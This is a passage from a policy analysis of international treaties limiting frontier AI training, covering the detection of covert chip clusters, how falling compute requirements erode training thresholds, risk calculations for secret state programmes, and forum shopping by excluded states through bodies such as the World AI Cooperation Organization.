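Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because small sites are far more numerous and look like ordinary buildings. Yet the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

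Sales records give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but they are probably spread among many owners in small lots. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone.

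Large sites are hard to hide because satellites can see them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders could still find most sites with about 10,000 H100s if the owners didn't try to hide them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to detect. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, the range Barnett gives for frontier training, if a government tried to hide it. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

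Inspections could help, but many would be needed. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates that fewer than 30,000 inspections a year would usually give a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. That is about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out, though inspectors might still miss a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 short-notice international inspections a year in each member state. Domestic officials would have to do almost all the rest, and they would be little use if their own government ran the secret programme.

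Training is also hard to disguise inside a data centre that inspectors monitor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that hiding it from power measurements can nearly double the compute required. Some verification could eventually happen on the chips, but experts disagree about whether rival states could rely on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

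Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find covert projects. A programme with 200 researchers would also employ electricians, network engineers and accountants, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and an AI agreement could pay whistleblowers too and offer them and their families asylum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a covert project's purchases could also leave financial records.

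A frontier programme with tens of thousands of chips would therefore have a good chance of being discovered today, but a small research programme would not. About half of the innovations behind two leading models of 2024 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop, according to earlier work by Barnett that Scher cites. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. A state could secretly keep its researchers in practice while it waited for training to become cheaper.

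### How fast the threshold fades

A limit in FLOP is a limit on capability only as long as developers need that much compute to reach the capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor f each year, a state that has a fraction 1/S of the necessary compute will have enough after this many years:

t = ln S / ln f

Suppose an excluded state has a thousandth of the compute needed for a frontier model of 2026. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the shortfall closes in about 6.3 years. The result depends heavily on the rate:

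| Annual fall in compute needed | 10-fold shortfall closes in | 100-fold shortfall | 1,000-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |

The threefold figure comes mainly from language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their rate as a halving every 8.4 months, or 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of two to six times, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60 times. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the true rate may be ten times or more, but changing some statistical assumptions could move an estimate by almost a factor of ten.

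A latecomer may move faster than the leaders did because it can copy what they have learned. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts about 20-fold algorithmic progress over the following year for developers who are catching up, with an 80% chance of between twofold and 200-fold. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Barnett both work. Sixfold progress a year is a reasonable middle estimate for a covert programme, and at that rate a 1,000-fold compute shortfall closes in just under four years.

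100 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. That is a thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, so a model trained on them in 2026 would be far behind the frontier. Around 2030, at the sixfold rate, the same chips could train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. Scher and colleagues think detection may start to become quite difficult for clusters of about this size.

Small programmes may gain less than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a state with 100 chips would wait longer than the table shows.

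Cheaper hardware would help an excluded state, but only if it could still buy new chips. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Combined with a sixfold yearly improvement in methods, this would cut the cost of a given capability ninefold a year. A state with a thousandth of the money needed for that capability could then afford it in 3.1 years.

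A state could take a shorter route by starting from an open-weight model and training it further. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would cap such further training at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. If the published or stolen model was already dangerous, the state could run it on a few chips without any further training.

An excluded state would still not necessarily catch up with the licensed developers. If they kept increasing their training compute fivefold a year, as they have recently, a state with a fixed number of chips would fall further behind. But it would catch up with the frontier of 2026. That may be what matters for safety, because a model that can help make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

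### Who keeps lowering the threshold

Scher and colleagues would slow the fall by banning research that makes training more efficient. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the four-year wait would become almost 40 years. He calls the guess speculative, and it could be badly wrong once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a covert programme would then need chips but hardly any experts.

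More efficient training methods would be a bigger problem for an agreement that licensed three states than for a universal cap. The licensed developers would keep looking for such methods, since that is a large part of their work, and every one they published or lost to a spy would help a covert programme. They could keep their research secret, but that would make outside scrutiny harder. Barnett considers progress of this kind almost impossible to reverse, the spread of chips difficult to reverse, and a state's refusal to accept inspectors reversible.

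### How much secret training would cancel the benefit

A simple calculation shows how much cheating the agreement could survive. Suppose the 20 developers in the earlier illustration, each with a 5% risk of disaster and a combined risk of 64%, are all in different states, and an agreement licenses three of those states. Each of the other 17 has a 10% chance of running a secret programme, and each secret programme has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. This risk is higher than for a licensed programme because a secret one has no outside auditors and must hurry to finish before it is discovered.

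Each excluded state now adds a risk of 2% instead of 5%, and the total becomes:

1 − 0.95³ × 0.98¹⁷ ≈ 39%

Restriction stops helping once the chance of a secret programme passes 25%, because 25% of 20% is the original 5%. This limit is the same for any number of excluded states, but it changes with the danger of a secret programme:

| Chance that each excluded state trains in secret | Total risk if a secret programme has a 10% chance of disaster | If 20% | If 40% |
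|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 28% | 39% |
| 10% | 28% | 39% | 57% |
| 25% | 44% | 64% | 86% |
| 40% | 57% | 79% | 96% |

The 10% chance of a secret programme is a guess. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret nuclear programme, or about 10% over 20 years. Frontier AI is useful to more governments than nuclear weapons are, so the chance could be higher. The 20% chance of disaster may be too high, since a hidden programme would probably have fewer chips and a weaker model. Detection would also lower the chance of disaster. If inspectors stopped half of all secret programmes in time, restriction would help as long as the chance of one starting stayed below 50%.

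The weakest assumption is that all 17 excluded states would otherwise train openly. If each had only a 20% chance of doing so, the risk without an agreement would be 28%, and the same agreement would raise it to 39%. The 25% limit is therefore best understood as a ratio. Restriction increases the risk if there is more than one secret programme for every four open ones it prevents.

The calculation leaves out at least three things:

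- Governments influence each other. If all 17 made the same choice, with a 10% chance that they all trained in secret, the total risk would be only 23%, but a disaster would be almost certain in the one case in ten where they did. One exposed programme could also persuade others to start their own.
- The licensed states might abuse their power.
- Enforcement could start a war. If it carried a 5% chance of a war as bad as an AI disaster, the total would rise from 39% to 42%.

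War is a plausible risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* observes that data centres are hard to hide and often physically vulnerable. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and later threatened a $30 billion site there. Those attacks were unrelated to limits on training. But if an agreement excluded India or Russia, its members could not bomb a data centre there without risking a nuclear response.

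### States that never join

A state outside the treaty would not violate it by training a frontier model, but Scher and colleagues still treat such states as one of the two main threats to their treaty, alongside secret programmes in member states. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

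The proposed treaty is designed to make it hard for states to stay outside. Its proponents expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every state and to suppress frontier training in the rest. The treaty encourages members to look for dangerous AI work in non-member states but does not require them to. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters under supervision. It would then face the treaty's penalties for non-members.

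Barnett thinks diplomatic pressure, sanctions or the threat of force could manage a few states that refused to cooperate. If those states held enough untracked chips, however, tracking everyone else's would be of little use. He also warns that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips first, so announcing negotiations could create some of the hidden capacity that inspectors would later have to find.

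One successful outsider could also cause the agreement to collapse. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may in some cases leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this would probably apply if a non-member had a realistic chance of overtaking the members. The members would have to detect such a rival quickly, since the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre now planned should take only 12 months to build.

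### The will to defect and the need to hide

Any ban forces a state that still wants to train a frontier model to hide its work or defend it. Whether exclusion also makes more states want to train one probably depends on why they wanted a model in the first place.

A ban would give states less reason to train a frontier model for economic purposes, because they could not openly sell access to a secret model and would pay more to train it. South Korea, for example, might decide to buy access from a licensed developer instead, provided that it trusted the supply. A state that wanted a model for its army or intelligence services could use it without telling anyone, so secrecy would be less of a drawback. The ban would therefore stop many of the commercial programmes but leave the military ones, which are probably more dangerous.

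Exclusion could also prompt new military programmes. If the licensed states' lead kept growing, a rival would have more to fear each year, while the falling threshold would make a covert programme cheaper. The nuclear record suggests that fear of a particular enemy is a stronger motive for such programmes than resentment of unequal status. Either a cap that also bound the licensed states or a guarantee of access and protection that excluded states believed would weaken that fear.

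Punishment affects a state's need to hide its training more than its wish to train. If members threatened to bomb any outsider that exceeded the limit, a determined government would have a strong reason to conceal its data centres and keep quiet about accidents. If they instead offered lighter penalties to outsiders that trained openly and admitted inspectors, more states might train, but fewer would do so in secret. In the calculation above, an open programme carries a 5% risk and a secret one 20%, so members would face less total risk as long as each secret programme that became open led to fewer than three additional open ones.

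## Rival organisations and forum shopping by excluded states

An excluded state can also openly oppose a limit on frontier training. Suppose Indonesia objected to an agreement that licensed only the United States, China and Britain. It could refuse to join, or join and press for better terms. It could raise the matter in another body where it had more allies, such as the UN General Assembly. It could also help found a new organisation with rules it preferred.

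Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the result one wants. Governments have done this for decades over trade, patents and weapons. In July 2026, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to create an international body for AI. That body might seem the obvious place for states excluded by a licence to turn.

### Choosing where to complain

A government with a trade complaint can often bring it either under a regional agreement or at the WTO. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that when a government chooses between them, it considers later cases as well as its chance of winning this one, because a ruling sets a precedent. A WTO precedent bears on all of the government's trade relations, rather than only those covered by the regional agreement. A government may want a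 precedent it can use against other countries but not one they can use against it, so it may choose the regional forum or not file at all.

South Korea would face a similar choice over an AI licence. It could argue before a worldwide body that any state with capable developers and good safety rules should qualify. If South Korea won, Iran could cite the decision. South Korea might therefore prefer a private settlement with Washington that gave it a licence but set no precedent for other states.

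Powerful states are better at forum shopping than weak ones. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the United States has led most of the successful cases. In one case, in the 1980s, American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries, which wanted weaker rules and had the votes to resist at the UN's intellectual property agency. The United States and other rich countries moved the subject into the trade talks that created the WTO. Developing countries expected to discuss mainly counterfeit goods, but they had to accept a far broader agreement to benefit from the tariff cuts.

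The licensed states could also shift discussions to forums that favour them. If a UN body began to discuss opening frontier training to more countries, the United States could move the subject into talks about chip exports, where it has much more to offer and to withhold.

### When a threat to leave works

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, examine how states use one international body to challenge another. Usually a dissatisfied group first tries to change the existing body from inside and fails. If the group has no alternative, it has to accept the existing rules. If it has a good alternative, the existing body will normally make concessions to avoid losing authority. A rival challenge becomes likely when other members don't believe the group will use its alternative, or when someone with a veto blocks the concession that would have kept the group in.

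An AI agreement that gave the United States and China each a veto would be prone to such failures, because either could block a concession the other thought wise.

Founding a rival organisation sometimes works. Germany believed that the International Energy Agency, which rich oil importers had founded in 1974, paid too little attention to renewable energy. It led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, with support from Denmark and Spain. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference, although the United States and the older agency's staff opposed the new agency. By January 2013 it had well over 100 signatories, including the United States, and the older agency had apparently become more positive about renewables. But Germany had money and influence that a coalition of poorer states would lack.

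The states that matter most may also stay out of a new treaty. Governments frustrated by weak rules on landmines negotiated a ban outside the existing weapons talks and signed it in December 1997. The United States, China and Russia opposed it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has the same limitation, and so would a treaty against frontier training written by the excluded states.

Opponents of an institution can challenge it in existing courts without founding a rival. The UN Security Council required all UN members to freeze the assets of people it had listed as linked to al-Qaeda. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi on the list, sued in the European Union's courts in 2001. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the regulation that applied the sanctions to him, because he had had no proper chance to defend himself. The ruling threatened to stop the EU's 27 member countries from carrying out the Council's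 orders, although it did not bind the Council itself.

In December 2009 the Council created the post of ombudsperson to review such cases. From 2011, if the ombudsperson recommended removing a name, the sanctions committee could overrule her only by consensus. According to Morse and Keohane, 26 people had come off the list through this procedure by 2013, and only three requests had failed. An AI licence could face a similar challenge, because it would rely on the Netherlands to withhold ASML's chip-making machines. A European court might refuse to enforce restrictions that gave the affected companies no hearing.

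*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that a challenge of this kind reduces cooperation at first but can increase it later. Contesting an institution requires sacrifices, so it shows that the dissatisfied states are serious, which makes a compromise easier to reach. This is less reassuring for AI than for energy policy, because a compromise would come too late if a dangerous training run went ahead during the dispute.

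### Broad membership or strict rules

Cihon and colleagues compare a single central body for AI with a patchwork of smaller ones. A central body can have great influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. A central body also spares poor countries the expense of sending experts to many meetings, but it can take years to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

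They conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork, since it could hinder better ones. They also expect that a body will have to either restrict its membership to impose strict rules or relax its rules to attract many members. A licence for three states would have strict rules, while the new organisation in Shanghai has a broad membership and light obligations.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

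China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at its annual AI conference in 2025. According to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, no country had formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European office that follows Chinese technical standards, lists them:

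- **Asia, including Russia:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
- **Europe:** Belarus and Serbia.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July. A Chinese research centre estimates that the 37 signatories account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, but SESEC points out that most have limited technical capabilities.

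No member of the European Union signed, nor did the United States, Japan, South Korea or India. India sent only a mid-level delegation to the conference. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, attributes India's absence from the signatories to its relations with China and to concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to BRICS with China, did not sign either.

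Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, examines the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI and aims to make AI available to everyone, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, create a non-discriminatory environment for AI development, and deal with AI's risks. The organisation would match countries that need AI with suppliers, help members build skills, align technical standards and encourage open-source work.

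None of the functions he lists would let the organisation license developers, inspect data centres or punish anyone. A Council of all the members would decide by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, with at least two-thirds of the members attending. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 could hold a meeting and 17 could pass a decision. China would have no veto under these rules, though it devised the organisation and hosts its headquarters. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so at first two states might be able to decide everything. Any member may leave on a year's notice.

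Members would pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves, so Chinese AI companies could help fund it.

### What members get

The most specific offers so far came from the Chinese government. At the conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he also promised AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. These offers are modest. Even if all the training places went to the other 36 signatories, each would get about 28 a year.

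Some governments may have joined mainly for this kind of help. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes Ethiopia's technology ministry as saying that joining reflected the country's commitment to AI, "digital transformation and international technology cooperation". The reported statement contains no complaint about exclusion, but this is only weak evidence about Ethiopia's motives, because Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and ministries rarely air grievances when they sign an agreement.

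UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that technology that would shape humanity's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He wanted every nation to have a say. Taken literally, his remark counts against any agreement in which three states make the decisions, but it does not rule out the compromise in which few states train frontier models and many decide the limits.

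His remark is also awkward given China's role as host. China is one of only two countries with many developers near the frontier, and it would probably be among the licensed few in any agreement it negotiated with the United States. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give vetoes only to those two countries. WAICO is therefore an organisation of mostly excluded states, led by a state that might help to exclude them.

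China could use that position to bargain for its partners, for example by demanding that licensed developers keep supplying them with models. Or it could accept a licence for itself and offer its partners training courses as compensation. Brazil and Indonesia would not know which option China preferred until the terms of a licence were being negotiated. If the United States and its allies instead formed a licensing group without China, as Belfield and Amodei propose in different ways, China would have a strong reason to turn WAICO into a rival.

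### The other forums

The UN General Assembly set up two new bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel gives impartial advice on risks and opportunities, and governments use the Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, to compare rules and practices. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says in UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* that "all 193 countries will have a seat at the table" for the first time. Magliveras thinks neither body can lead to binding rules and sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

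WAICO's agreement commits it to supporting the UN process, but Magliveras expects WAICO to influence that process too. If WAICO produced detailed rules while UN talks were still under way, UN negotiators might have to start from them. An excluded state could then draft a position through WAICO and seek wider support for it at the UN.

The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in early 2026, was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023. AllMind, a website for investors, reports that the United States and China signed its declaration and that Pakistan did not. The declaration launched voluntary schemes to share AI tools and examples of their use. In its policy brief *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, suggests linking the summit's results to the work of the UN panel and Dialogue.

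American groupings are built around supply chains. The State Department's main one is Pax Silica, which India's World cites as an example of access that depends on trust and political alignment. At the New Delhi summit, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards.

| Forum | Participants | What an excluded state could get | Power over frontier training |
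|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 37 signatories, led by China | Training courses, shared standards and introductions to suppliers | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members may join the Dialogue | Scientific advice and a place to complain | None |
| New Delhi summit | A broad group that included both the United States and China | Voluntary sharing of tools | None |
| Pax Silica | Partners that Washington trusts | Closer ties to American suppliers, on conditions | Indirect, through access to chips and equipment |

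Many states use several of these forums at once and do not behave as if they had joined one bloc and broken with the other. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement, and all eleven can take part in the UN Dialogue. Vietnam has also signed, though its factories assemble and test chips for foreign companies. India has not joined WAICO, but it hosted the New Delhi summit and belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, through which Beijing plans to expand WAICO's work.

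### When middle powers would hedge, align or pool

Most middle powers have some choice between keeping several suppliers (hedging), committing to one leading state (aligning) and building something together (pooling). In a Carnegie study, Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that the best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how large the gap is between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives (the frontier premium). These two variables produce four scenarios, which they call Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

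Hedging makes sense when the premium is small. According to India's World, some Indian start-ups already hedge by starting on leading American models and later switching to Chinese open-weight ones, which can cost a tenth as much to run. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) similarly finds that African developers choose models for practical reasons of affordability, access and agency. If progress is also slow, these users lose little by waiting for a cheaper copy. Fast progress would force them to adopt each new generation quickly, but they could still choose whose model to use.

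In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group has systems that others cannot easily copy, and Washington has the motive and the means to restrict them. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think that some middle powers should then seek a position in the supply chain that the United States would hesitate to lose. The Netherlands has such a position through ASML. Kenya has no obvious equivalent, so it would probably have to align with a leading state on that state's terms. The June 2026 cut-off showed that those terms can change quickly.

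A large premium with slow progress would give excluded states more time to pool resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve real choice. On Epoch AI's figures, countries other than the United States and China have together added more AI compute since 2022 than China has. Those countries would have enough chips for a serious joint project if they could combine them, but the chips are spread across many countries and companies, and their owners already use them for other work.

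A licensing agreement could change which scenario these countries face. Hedging is easy now, but a ban on publishing frontier models would make it harder. If the licensed states also let their own developers advance at full speed, the result would look much like Chokepoint World. If they slowed those developers instead, everyone else would have more time, but some might use it to build a rival project.

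### What a rival bloc would have to supply

Speeches and votes in a rival organisation could make a licence less legitimate, but a bloc could undermine it in practice only by giving an excluded state chips, models or protection from the licensed states' penalties. A government that knowingly let smugglers ship chips through its ports would count as a supplier.

Models are the easiest to provide, and the evidence for them is strongest. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, that put the use of Chinese models at 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the last week of June 2026, 78% more than American ones. One marketplace is a poor sample of the world, and US restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models were in force that whole week. Still, many users clearly have an alternative to American suppliers.

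States don't need WAICO to get Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish their weights for anyone. An Indian company can download the same model as a Pakistani one. This supply depends on China staying outside a ban on publication. If China accepted a licence on the condition that its developers kept frontier weights private, the other 36 signatories would lose their main source of new models, although they could keep the old ones.

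Chips are a bigger obstacle. Neither WAICO's listed functions nor the pledges that China Economic Review reports include a supply of advanced chips. The platform for matching buyers with suppliers might eventually help, but Chinese developers are short of chips themselves. The United States has far more to offer. A headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that Washington relaxed its chip curbs on the United Arab Emirates after the country supported it in the Iran conflict. If so, the Emirates gained easier access to chips through political alignment, but with a state that would almost certainly hold a licence.

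Protection is the least developed of the three. China, Russia and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons, and a licensed state would hesitate to bomb a data centre that one of them had promised to defend. But WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and Magliveras lists no duty for members to defend one another or share the burden of sanctions. A member could seek a promise of defence from Beijing separately, as American allies have from Washington.

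WAICO therefore poses little threat to a licence that includes both China and the United States, because its members would have no other supplier of frontier models and few chips of their own. A licence that excluded China would face a rival with strong models, a large industry and an organisation already in place.

The danger from a rival project would depend heavily on how it operated. In the earlier illustration, three licensed developers with a 5% risk each have a combined 14% risk of disaster. If a rival bloc ran a fourth project openly and with equal care, the combined risk would rise to about 19%. If the bloc rushed training and kept inspectors out, and its project carried a 20% risk as a result, the combined risk would be 31%. The licensed states would then have good reason to offer the bloc inspections and a route to a licence, even if they would rather it did not train at all.
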